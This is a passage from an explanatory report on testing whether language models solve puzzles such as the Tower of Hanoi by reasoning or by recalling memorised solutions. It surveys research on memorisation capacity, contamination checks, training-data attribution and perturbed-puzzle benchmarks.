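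The results for Ford–Fulkerson were more uneven. GPT-4 scored 1.76 for explaining the algorithm but only 1.27 for carrying it out on a moderately hard network. It scored 0.63 for producing examples and 0.13 for extrapolation, where doctoral students scored 1.60 and 1.40. When the researchers asked for a network that needed exactly six paths, six of nine students gave the simple answer of six parallel routes, and the other three didn't try. None of the models' networks needed six. A good explanation from these models was therefore weak evidence that they could use the algorithm. Welsh and Huizinga similarly found that students' explanations only partly predicted their Hanoi scores.

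The models were also poor at correcting errors. When asked about a true statement, they often tried to refute it with a counterexample. GPT-3.5 generally presented the counterexample as valid even when its own figures contradicted it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o identified the failure but kept generating new counterexamples, sometimes until the text became nonsense.

The comparison with people is rough because ten doctoral students were split across two algorithms and three versions of the survey, so some averages must rest on very few answers. Reid and Vempala decline to conclude that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than undergraduates did. They argue that it wasn't just repeating answers, because the random numbers made the exact calculations almost certainly new. They answer the question of where it got the method by noting that students have read about these algorithms too. A model can therefore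 earn the same marks on their scale by recalling an algorithm as by deriving it.

These scores are out of date, because the three models came before reasoning models. According to Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model can't have copied a published solution.

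### Whether process matters

Such results have sharpened the disagreement between the two views. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. He wants models that solve important problems and speed up science, and he dismisses Apple's puzzle results as a quirk of obsolete models. His position is strongest where answers are easy to check, as Hanoi solutions are. But he also says that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would, and a correct proof doesn't establish how the model reasoned.

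Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that how much a model's process matters depends on what the model is used for. Nobody knows which statistical associations Google's AlphaFold relies on to predict protein structures, she says, but its predictions seem to work. Still, she wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them, including in fields where answers are hard to verify. In her research, reasoning models did well on visual puzzles partly by using surface-level shortcuts. In the Tower of Hanoi, a similar shortcut would be to always move disk 1 to C first, which is correct for three, five or seven disks but wrong for four.

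Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. This sounds like the ability view. A tester can measure reliability by sampling, but Shieber's formula covers only the range from which the tester draws the questions, so testing a model on a thousand random puzzles with ten disks can't guarantee anything about its performance with twelve.

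Evidence of how a model produces its moves would help a tester predict whether its success with ten disks will extend to twelve. If the model is carrying out the recursive method, twelve disks should add no difficulty except more chances to make a mistake. If it is doing what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval" from its training text, success with ten disks is much weaker evidence that it can solve twelve.

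## How solutions get stored in a model, and how to check for them

A model can retrieve a solution only if training has left some trace of it in the weights. Training may leave a list of moves, a method for finding them, or nothing usable, depending on how often a text appeared in the training data and what else the model had to learn.

### How repetition makes text reproducible

Each training step makes the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. A page that appears once has a small effect, and later adjustments for other pages can cancel it. If the same list of moves appears hundreds of times, the effects add up. Eventually the next token in the list is the most probable one at every point, and a model that starts the list will produce the rest.

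Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training data is public. They gave each model the opening of a passage from that data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Models succeeded more often when they were larger, when the passage appeared more times in the data and when the opening was longer. The largest model, with 6 billion weights (also called parameters), completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately favoured repeated passages in their sample, so the rates for ordinary text would be much lower.

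How well a model memorises a passage depends on the number of copies in its training data, the total size of that data, and when the copies appear. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen passages into training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. Models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens of text rather than 100 billion. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer reproduced them.

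von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, repeated book excerpts up to 128 times while training a model with 3 billion parameters. They looked for 32-token passages that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing exactly, and found 3,279, about 1% of those tested. The rate was low partly because they tested from random points in the excerpts, and the model recalled the beginnings much better.

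This makes verbatim recall plausible for the seven-move Tower of Hanoi solution, which is short and common, but much less plausible for the 1,023-move ten-disk solution, unless some version of that list is on a great many pages. A model might still seem to have memorised a list that appeared only once in its training data. According to *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, such apparent cases are often reconstructions from templates or frequent patterns. A Hanoi list consists almost entirely of repeated patterns, so a model could reconstruct it this way.

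### When training leaves a method

Training can also replace stored answers with a procedure. A clear example is a tiny network that learned modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, totals restart at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

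| Passes through the training pairs | Answers on training pairs | Answers on other pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | become correct | mostly wrong | it memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | correct | still mostly wrong | a general method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | correct | become correct | the memorised answers fade |

Researchers call this delayed success on new cases *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method by studying the weights. The network treats numbers as angles, and it does the following at each of five frequencies *k*:

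1. It converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of the angles 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113.
2. It combines these, using the standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

At any single frequency, some wrong answer scores about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. Adding the scores from all five frequencies separates the correct answer from the others, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another.

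To check that the network used this method, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, whereas removing everything else improved them. Early in training, though, the network could answer the training pairs correctly without those frequencies. It answered those pairs from memory after 1,400 passes and by calculation after 14,000, but its answers were correct both times and so didn't reveal the change.

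The networks switched from memorised answers to the general method only when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or a similar penalty. The general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so the penalty gradually pushes the networks towards it.

Other small networks grok modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3²⁺⁴, or 3⁶, which is 1. Earlier analysts missed this because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition.

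The experiments show that gradually adjusting weights can produce a real algorithm, but these networks differ greatly from a language model. They were trained on one task, with thousands of passes over the same examples and no text describing the method. A language model has usually been trained on explanations of the recursive Hanoi method, which make a general procedure easier to learn.

### Approximate retrieval

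*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) offers a hypothesis that lies between a stored list of solutions and a learned algorithm. It describes a language model as reconstructing a likely continuation word by word, rather than returning exactly what was stored, as a database does. Kambhampati calls this reconstruction approximate retrieval. The output may match no single document and still depend entirely on similar ones.

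A model might have stored the seven-move pattern for moving three disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The six-disk solution consists of eight copies of that pattern with different peg labels, separated by seven moves of the larger disks. The model could piece the solution together from these parts, choosing labels that tend to follow one another in similar texts. If it always chose correctly, its 63 moves would match those of a solver that worked out the labels from the goal.

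Kambhampati's view of reasoning models seems to have changed. In 2024 his group's paper *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* called OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, fundamentally different from earlier models, and discussed it under a heading about moving from approximate retrieval to "approximate reasoning". In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". His working hypothesis is that they still retrieve, and that what they do is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling words to jog one's memory, and thinks that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm".

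One reason he gives is that writing out the steps before the solution is harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That may be true when the answer is short. It's less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the answer is itself a long list of steps and the recursive method is much shorter.

Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, reports the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model first recalled that "the classic solution" is recursive, then gave the formula for the number of moves and tried to remember an iterative version. If the text reflects what the model was doing, it was retrieving an algorithm rather than a list of moves.

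The hypothesis is hard to test because it sets no limit on how approximate the retrieval can be. If combining fragments of many documents into a new and correct argument counts as retrieval, little is left to call reasoning. Its one useful prediction is that success should depend on how much similar text was in the training data. A solver that computes its moves should instead fail more often as the number of steps grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, both factors usually change with puzzle size, since larger puzzles need more moves and their solutions are presumably also rarer on the web. Kambhampati's own test avoids this problem by renaming the objects and actions in a planning task, which makes the text unfamiliar without adding steps.

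### What fits in the weights

A model can memorise only a limited amount of information, and researchers have measured this limit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would still take to encode the sequences using the model. The reduction from the original number of bits is the amount the model had memorised.

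As the number of sequences grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

Capacity depends on the set-up, and other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after a thousand exposures to each fact, and 0.7 when the parameters are compressed to four bits each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks learning random labels.

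The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. Each move goes from one peg to another, and there are six such pairs, so a move takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits to store and the whole list takes about 2.7 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, so the list would take up less than a thousandth of its capacity.

The 15 puzzle, by contrast, has too many arrangements for the billion-parameter model to store a best move for each. It has fifteen numbered tiles and one gap in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. From the solved position, a player can reach 16!/2, or about 10¹³, arrangements. Choosing among four directions takes two bits, so a table with one best move for each arrangement would need about 2 × 10¹³ bits. That is about 5,800 times the model's capacity. Even a model with a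 trillion parameters would be too small by a factor of nearly six. Under the lower estimates of capacity, the table would exceed both models' capacity by even more, while the 20-disk Hanoi list would still fit easily.

So a billion-parameter model that reliably solved random 15-puzzle positions couldn't be using a full table. It might still have memorised positions close to the goal, which is why the tester must draw positions at random. The calculation assumes that the table has no regularities that a model could exploit. It does have some, since a short search program can generate every entry, but a model that exploits them is using something more general than a list.

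For the Tower of Hanoi, a model's storage capacity does little to rule out memorisation. A table giving the next move for every pair of current and goal positions with ten disks would need about 5.5 billion bits, since no position has more than three legal moves. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with two billion parameters could hold the table if it stored nothing else. At 0.7 bits per parameter, it would need about eight billion parameters.

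Morris and colleagues also found that on ordinary text, models began to do better on new passages only once the training data exceeded their capacity. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples to save space. Modern language models train on far more text than they can store, so this should apply to them overall. But the Hanoi lists are small enough that a model could still memorise them.

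### Searching the training data

A model's capacity limits how much it could have stored. A tester can check whether a particular solution was available to the model by looking for contamination, which is the presence of a test item or its solution in the training data.

If the training data is public, the tester can search it for runs of consecutive tokens from the solution. The result depends on how long a run must be to count as a match. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's contamination check for GPT-4 used a shared run of 50 characters, and Meta's for Llama 3 used eight tokens.

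Short runs of moves produce false alarms, particularly for the Tower of Hanoi, because the same few moves recur throughout every solution. Long runs can also mislead, because one solution can contain another. The twelve-disk solution begins with all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk solution, so a search could find the ten-disk solution on a page that never mentions ten disks.

Misses are the more serious problem. A search for "disk 1, A to C" won't find the same move written as [1, 0, 2] or as a sentence about the small ring and the right-hand pole. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites a finding that near-copies add about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies.

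Liu and colleagues took a passage of about 1,000 characters and produced up to 2,000 damaged copies, replacing many of the tokens in each with random ones. Even when about half the tokens were random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original passage word for word. A search of the training data for any reasonably long run of the original text would have found nothing.

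### Asking the model to finish the solution

When the training data is secret, a tester can give the model the first part of a text and see whether it produces the rest. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this test wrongly suggests memorisation by trying it on GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection from the one the passages came from. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, which had trained on the passages' collection, completed 40%.

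Liu and colleagues checked more directly by finding passages that a model could complete, deleting them from the training data and training a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages exactly. When the researchers deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, that figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages still completed after the first kind of deletion had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Many of those still completed after the stricter deletion were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

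The test can also miss text that the model has stored, because recall depends on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 produced the first 824 digits of pi when the prompt gave the opening digits of both *e* and pi, but far fewer with a slightly worse prompt.

The completion test is nearly useless for a standard Tower of Hanoi solution. The puzzle has only one shortest solution, so the first half of the move list determines the second, and a model that computes each move will pass even if it has never seen the list. A better test would use moves that the puzzle doesn't determine. For example, if a solution on a web page includes an unnecessary detour, and the model reproduces that detour when given the moves before it, the model more likely recalled the solution than computed it.

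### Comparing probabilities

Models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text outside it. A tester with access to the probabilities can therefore compare a well-known puzzle with a reworded version. But the original may get a higher probability simply because its wording is more natural. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by taking pairs of sentences with the same meaning and randomly choosing which sentence from each pair to insert in the training data.

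They also tested how well probabilities distinguish inserted text from omitted text. The scores below are for their model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. A score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted text above a random omitted one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover three kinds of text and four versions of the test.

| Copies in the training data | Score |
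|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The test works well only for text that appears many times in the training data. Yet in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Contamination may therefore affect a score before this kind of test can reliably detect it. Morris and colleagues predict that the simplest version of the test will do no better than chance on an average piece of text when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all contemporary models.

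The test might well detect a famous description of the Tower of Hanoi, which isn't average text. A high probability for the moves themselves wouldn't by itself show memorisation, because a model that can work out the next move will also assign it a high probability. A fairer test would compare the probabilities of the usual list of moves and the same list with the pegs renamed, since renaming them makes the moves no harder to compute.

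### Tracing an answer to its sources

Training-data attribution asks which documents made an answer more likely. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a document *x* and an answer whose log-probability is *f*,

influence = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*),

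where *L*(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document, ∇ gives the effect of small changes in the weights, and *H* describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

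Documents that gave the formula for the slope of a line, or a program to compute it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, as we would expect if the models had learned a procedure from it.

The study examined only a small sample of the training data, so it may have missed more influential documents, and it did not cover the later stages of training. Its questions were also simple, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and its models predate reasoning models. These limits make it a stretch to conclude that a current model solves the Tower of Hanoi with a learned procedure.

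Some newer work changes the training data instead of estimating the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many such experiments in a single training run, so the direct method takes less compute. In one experiment, the researchers deleted every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages before training a billion-parameter model. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on particular kinds of text generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills. This supports the idea that models can learn procedures from examples of them.

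### Opportunity and use

Finding a solution in the training data proves that the model could have memorised it, but not that the model used it. Ruis and colleagues found worked steps for 13 of their 20 arithmetic questions in documents that were not among the most influential, so the models don't seem to have relied on those steps.

A model can memorise a test item and still be unable to use it. Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, into a model's training data, then tested the model on the same questions with a blank to fill. The more copies the training data contained, the worse the model did.

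A search of the training data may miss a solution that appears there in different words, but training on a reworded version doesn't always help a model. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply the personal details, while models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, failed to answer the originals.

Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi were clearly available in the training data, so a tester doesn't need to search for them. To show that a model depended on them, a tester would have to remove the move lists, programs and explanations in every notation, then retrain the model. A tester who can't do this can instead change the puzzle so that the published solutions no longer work.

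## Testing by changing a known puzzle

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to a known puzzle, made to see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some perturbations keep the solution: if the tester renames the pegs X, Y and Z, the same seven moves still solve the three-disk Tower of Hanoi under the new names. Others change the solution, so the well-known sequence of moves no longer works.

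A model that fails a known puzzle when only the names are changed was relying on the familiar words, but a model that succeeds may only have put the new names into a memorised solution. Changing the puzzle so that it needs a different solution is a stricter test, because the memorised solution is now wrong. Testers should record the model's answer as well as whether it was right, since they can easily recognise the original puzzle's solution.

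### Five changes to the Tower of Hanoi

The table shows how three solvers of the standard three-disk puzzle would handle five changes to it. One recites the stored list, one follows the cyclic rule (the smallest disk moves from A to C to B) and one uses goal recursion.

| Change | Shortest solution | Stored list | Cyclic rule | Goal recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is peg B | 7 moves | builds the tower on C | builds the tower on C | solves it |
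| Pegs are X, Y and Z; disks, from smallest to largest, are 2, 3 and 1 | the usual 7 moves, translated | names pegs that don't exist | solves it | solves it |
| Scrambled start: disk 1 on B, disk 2 on C, disk 3 on A | 7 moves | illegal first move | returns to the start after 6 moves | solves it |
| One move from completion: disk 1 on B, the others on C | 1 move | illegal first move | returns to the start after 6 moves | solves it |
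| No direct moves between A and C | 26 moves | banned first move | banned first move | banned first move, unless the solver changes the method |

If the goal is peg B instead of peg C, a solver that knows why the cyclic rule works can reverse the direction and succeed, but one that has learned only the rule for reaching C will finish on the wrong peg.

The new disk names reuse the number 1 for the largest disk. This catches a solver that translates the peg names but still begins by moving disk 1, which is now at the bottom of the stack. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) randomly shuffles the disk labels, also to exclude memorised solutions.

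From the scrambled start, goal recursion moves the two smaller disks to B, moves disk 3 to C, and then stacks the smaller disks on top of it. The cyclic rule never builds the tower on C. After six moves every disk is back where it began, and if the solver tries the other direction, the rule builds the tower on B.

The position of disk 1 in the nearly finished tower also matters. If disk 1 were on A, the first move of the stored list would complete the puzzle, and a checker that stopped there would pass a solver that was only reciting the list.

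A model may fail an altered puzzle simply because it is harder than the original, so the length of each solution matters. The new goal and the scrambled start both take seven moves, like the original, and the nearly finished tower takes one. If a model solves the standard puzzle but fails the nearly finished one, the number of moves doesn't explain the failure. The ban on direct moves lengthens the solution to 26 moves, so that version should be compared with the standard five-disk puzzle, which takes 31. If a model solves the five-disk puzzle but fails the 26-move one, length doesn't explain that failure either.

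### What the ban on direct moves tests

Hinz and Mehiri (2026), in *The Weighted Tower of Hanoi*, prove that moving *n* disks from A to C takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves when nobody may move a disk directly between those pegs. The largest disk has to stop at B on the way, so it moves twice. The solver therefore does the following:

1. Move the smaller disks from A to C.
2. Move the largest disk from A to B.
3. Move the smaller disks back from C to A.
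4. Move the largest disk from B to C.
5. Move the smaller disks from A to C again.

If *b*ₙ is the number of moves, then *b*ₙ = 3*b*ₙ₋₁ + 2, which gives 2, 8 and 26 for one, two and three disks.

The textbook recursion for the standard Tower of Hanoi fails immediately on the variant known as the linear Tower of Hanoi, so the solver needs a different algorithm. But solving the variant doesn't necessarily show that a model derived that algorithm, because a solution has been published and the model could have read it.

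Another, less obvious weakness of the test is that a solver can produce all 26 moves without any plan, just by obeying the rules and never undoing its previous move. When disk 1 is on B, no other disk can move, and disk 1 can go only to A or C. When disk 1 is on A or C, it can go only to B, and the other two pegs allow at most one move between them. So there are never more than two legal moves, and after the first turn one of them undoes the previous move. Success is therefore good evidence that a model isn't using a stored seven-move list, but almost no evidence that it understands the strategy.

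Penalising a move makes a better test than banning it. Suppose a move between A and C adds 4 points, any other move adds 1, and the model has to solve the puzzle for three disks with the lowest total. The usual seven moves include three between A and C, so they total 16 points. Avoiding those moves altogether takes 26 moves, at 1 point each. The lowest possible total is 12, which requires the smallest disk to go through B whenever it travels between A and C, and the largest to move directly from A to C. Hinz and Mehiri show in general when the detour gives a lower total, and they know of no earlier description of this switch in the literature on the puzzle. A model could still find the answer by searching through positions, but it is less likely to have read it.

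### Stock answers to altered puzzles

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of this idea on famous puzzles. It used 149 handwritten variants of 25 riddles and logic problems, with a constraint, a number or some other detail changed so that the correct answer was different. It tested eleven models on the variants. The strongest models had come close to perfect accuracy on the originals.

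| Model | Variants solved, out of 149 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |
| InternLM | 40 | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1% |

The researchers call it *phantom recall* when a model confidently reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits the puzzle. In one example, the familiar puzzle has three ants on the corners of a triangle. Each ant randomly chooses a direction and walks along the edge, and the question is how likely two ants are to collide. They avoid a collision only if all three choose the same direction, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the answer is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants go clockwise and can't collide, but the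 GPT, Gemini and Claude models all used the standard calculation and answered 3/4. In another altered puzzle, a man needs exactly four litres of water and already has four litres in one of his jugs, but a model said he would have to pour once.

Some of the failures are less clear. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", one full of trained shooters, and one full of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The models chose the lions, saying they would be dead or too weak to hurt him. That is the usual answer when the lions have starved for much longer, but it is wrong here. The official answer is the first room, apparently because the fires are in fireplaces, but a careful person could reject that too. A few questions like this would make the models' scores lower than they should be.

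The comparison between models is also rough, because three people marked the six closed models' answers while an automatic marker scored the five open models' answers. The automatic marker agreed with the human markers about 96% of the time. The table therefore doesn't reliably show that a small Qwen model reasons better than GPT-4o.

The paper's abstract states that models do significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, but the paper gives no score for people solving them. Its human evaluators marked answers and analysed reasoning steps.

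The reasoning model in each company's pair solved more variants. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. Each pair consists of two different models rather than one model with its chain of thought switched on and off, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

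### When the model takes the change for a mistake

The altered ant puzzle has the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which is an odd phrase. One of the models explicitly took this to mean "randomly pick a direction" and solved that version instead. A person might well do the same, so the wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to read the question.

This can happen with the Tower of Hanoi too. Shojaee and colleagues reproduce a model's chain of thought on a two-disk puzzle whose stated goal showed only disk 1 on the last peg. The model wrote that there seemed to be "a typo or incomplete information", so it assumed the standard goal and moved both disks there, which was reasonable given the missing disk.

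A tester can remove most of this doubt by telling the model that the puzzle differs from the standard version and, for example, that the goal really is peg B. It also helps to have the model restate the start, the goal and the rules before solving the puzzle. If it restates the altered puzzle correctly and then prints the standard solution, it can't have done so because it took the change for a typing error.

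Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried something close to this by telling the five open models not to use memorised solutions and not to assume standard interpretations unless the puzzle stated them. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. Qwen, for example, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%, and InternLM from 26.8% to 36.9%. The same prompt also told the models to read the problem twice and check their work, so some of the gain may have come from that. Even if the whole gain came from removing the doubt about typing errors, the models still failed on many variants.

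### People and riddles

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between October 2024 and May 2025. The closest evidence for 2026 models is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and a hundred adults answered six each.

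| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average accuracy | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, average accuracy | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and averaged 91% across both versions. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

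People also fall for altered riddles, so tests of models need a human comparison. Fascendini and colleagues gave people the same questions as the models. The participants gave a non-literal answer to about 12% of the altered riddles, compared with about 50% for the models. But the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and those people are the most likely to give the stock answer. A fairer comparison with models that have read the originals would include them.

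The study's best evidence for recall comes from a completion test, in which each model received the first 40% of an original riddle and had to supply the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 means no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). If the altered riddles were simply harder or badly worded, that would not obviously explain why models did worse on the ones whose originals they had memorised better.

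None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show how these models answer quickly, but they are weak evidence of how the same models would do with room to reason, especially since o3 did much better than GPT-4o on Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants.

### Changing only the words

Mystery Blocksworld takes the opposite approach, keeping the solution and replacing the words. In the original, Blocksworld, the solver rearranges blocks into a required set of stacks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking one block at a time. The mystery version has the same rules but gives the actions and relations irrelevant names, so "pick up" might become "attack". Researchers call this deceptive disguising. In randomised disguising, the names are random letters and digits. A program that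 searches through positions would do equally well on all three versions.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (February 2023) reported the first results on models from the GPT-3 generation. When asked for shortest plans in the disguised versions, they solved no more than 8 of 600 problems. A second paper with the same main title (May 2023) tested GPT-4. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, one with deceptive names and none with random names. When the researchers wrote the problems in a formal planning language instead of English, it solved 106 ordinary problems and three deceptive ones. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests whose later versions include GPT-4, reported another set of runs in which GPT-4 solved 26 deceptive problems out of 600 and 12 random ones. GPT-4 solved far fewer disguised problems than ordinary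 ones, and the researchers concluded that its success on the ordinary version was more likely pattern matching than reasoning.

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained specifically on Blocksworld gave even clearer evidence of template recall. It solved none of the disguised problems and kept producing the original actions instead of the renamed ones. The paper also offers a more favourable interpretation, that the model had recognised the familiar puzzle despite the new names. If so, it still failed to use the vocabulary it had been told to use.

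The best models' scores on ordinary Blocksworld had risen to 62.6% by September 2024, just as the first reasoning models were arriving. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that score for Llama 3.1 405B. In the most recent disguising experiment, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them.

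Each problem kept its rules and its shortest solution at every stage, so longer or more complicated plans can't explain the decline from 67.5% to 40%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 40 problems. The 95% interval is 52% to 80% for the 67.5% figure and 26% to 55% for the 40% figure. The model attempted every problem, and its extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point.

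The model still had 16 successes once all the names were meaningless, whereas a solver that relied only on familiar words should have had almost none. Given the drop, familiar words seem to have helped the model considerably, but they do not seem to explain all of its ability, at least on small problems. In the set from which the 40 came, the typical shortest plan had four moves.

Renaming doesn't make a plan longer, but it may make the problem harder to read and keep in mind, because a random string doesn't remind the solver what an action does the way "stack" does. One control is to supply a dictionary that translates the strange names back into the ordinary ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* argues that a model that can combine reasoning steps should then translate the problem, solve it in familiar terms and close most of the gap between its scores on the original and renamed versions.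 If the gap remained, the unfamiliar names would be a less convincing explanation for it. Methods that examine a model's activations could investigate whether it makes such a translation internally without being told to.

Beyer and Reed (2025) extend the renaming test to two famous grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns what. They combine it with new puzzles in 42 sizes and 12 levels of difficulty, so they can compare the effect of strange words with that of a harder problem.

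### A score for memorisation

Renaming or altering a puzzle lets researchers compare a model's performance before and after the change. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) express that comparison as a single number in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Alice says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Alice must be a knight and Bob a knave. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, Alice must be a knave and Bob a knight. The wording has hardly changed, and the solver needs the same kind of reasoning.

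The memorisation score is

score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a small change.

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and fails the altered versions of 36 of those 90, its accuracy is 0.90 and its failure share is 0.40. The score is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, which is the share of all the puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

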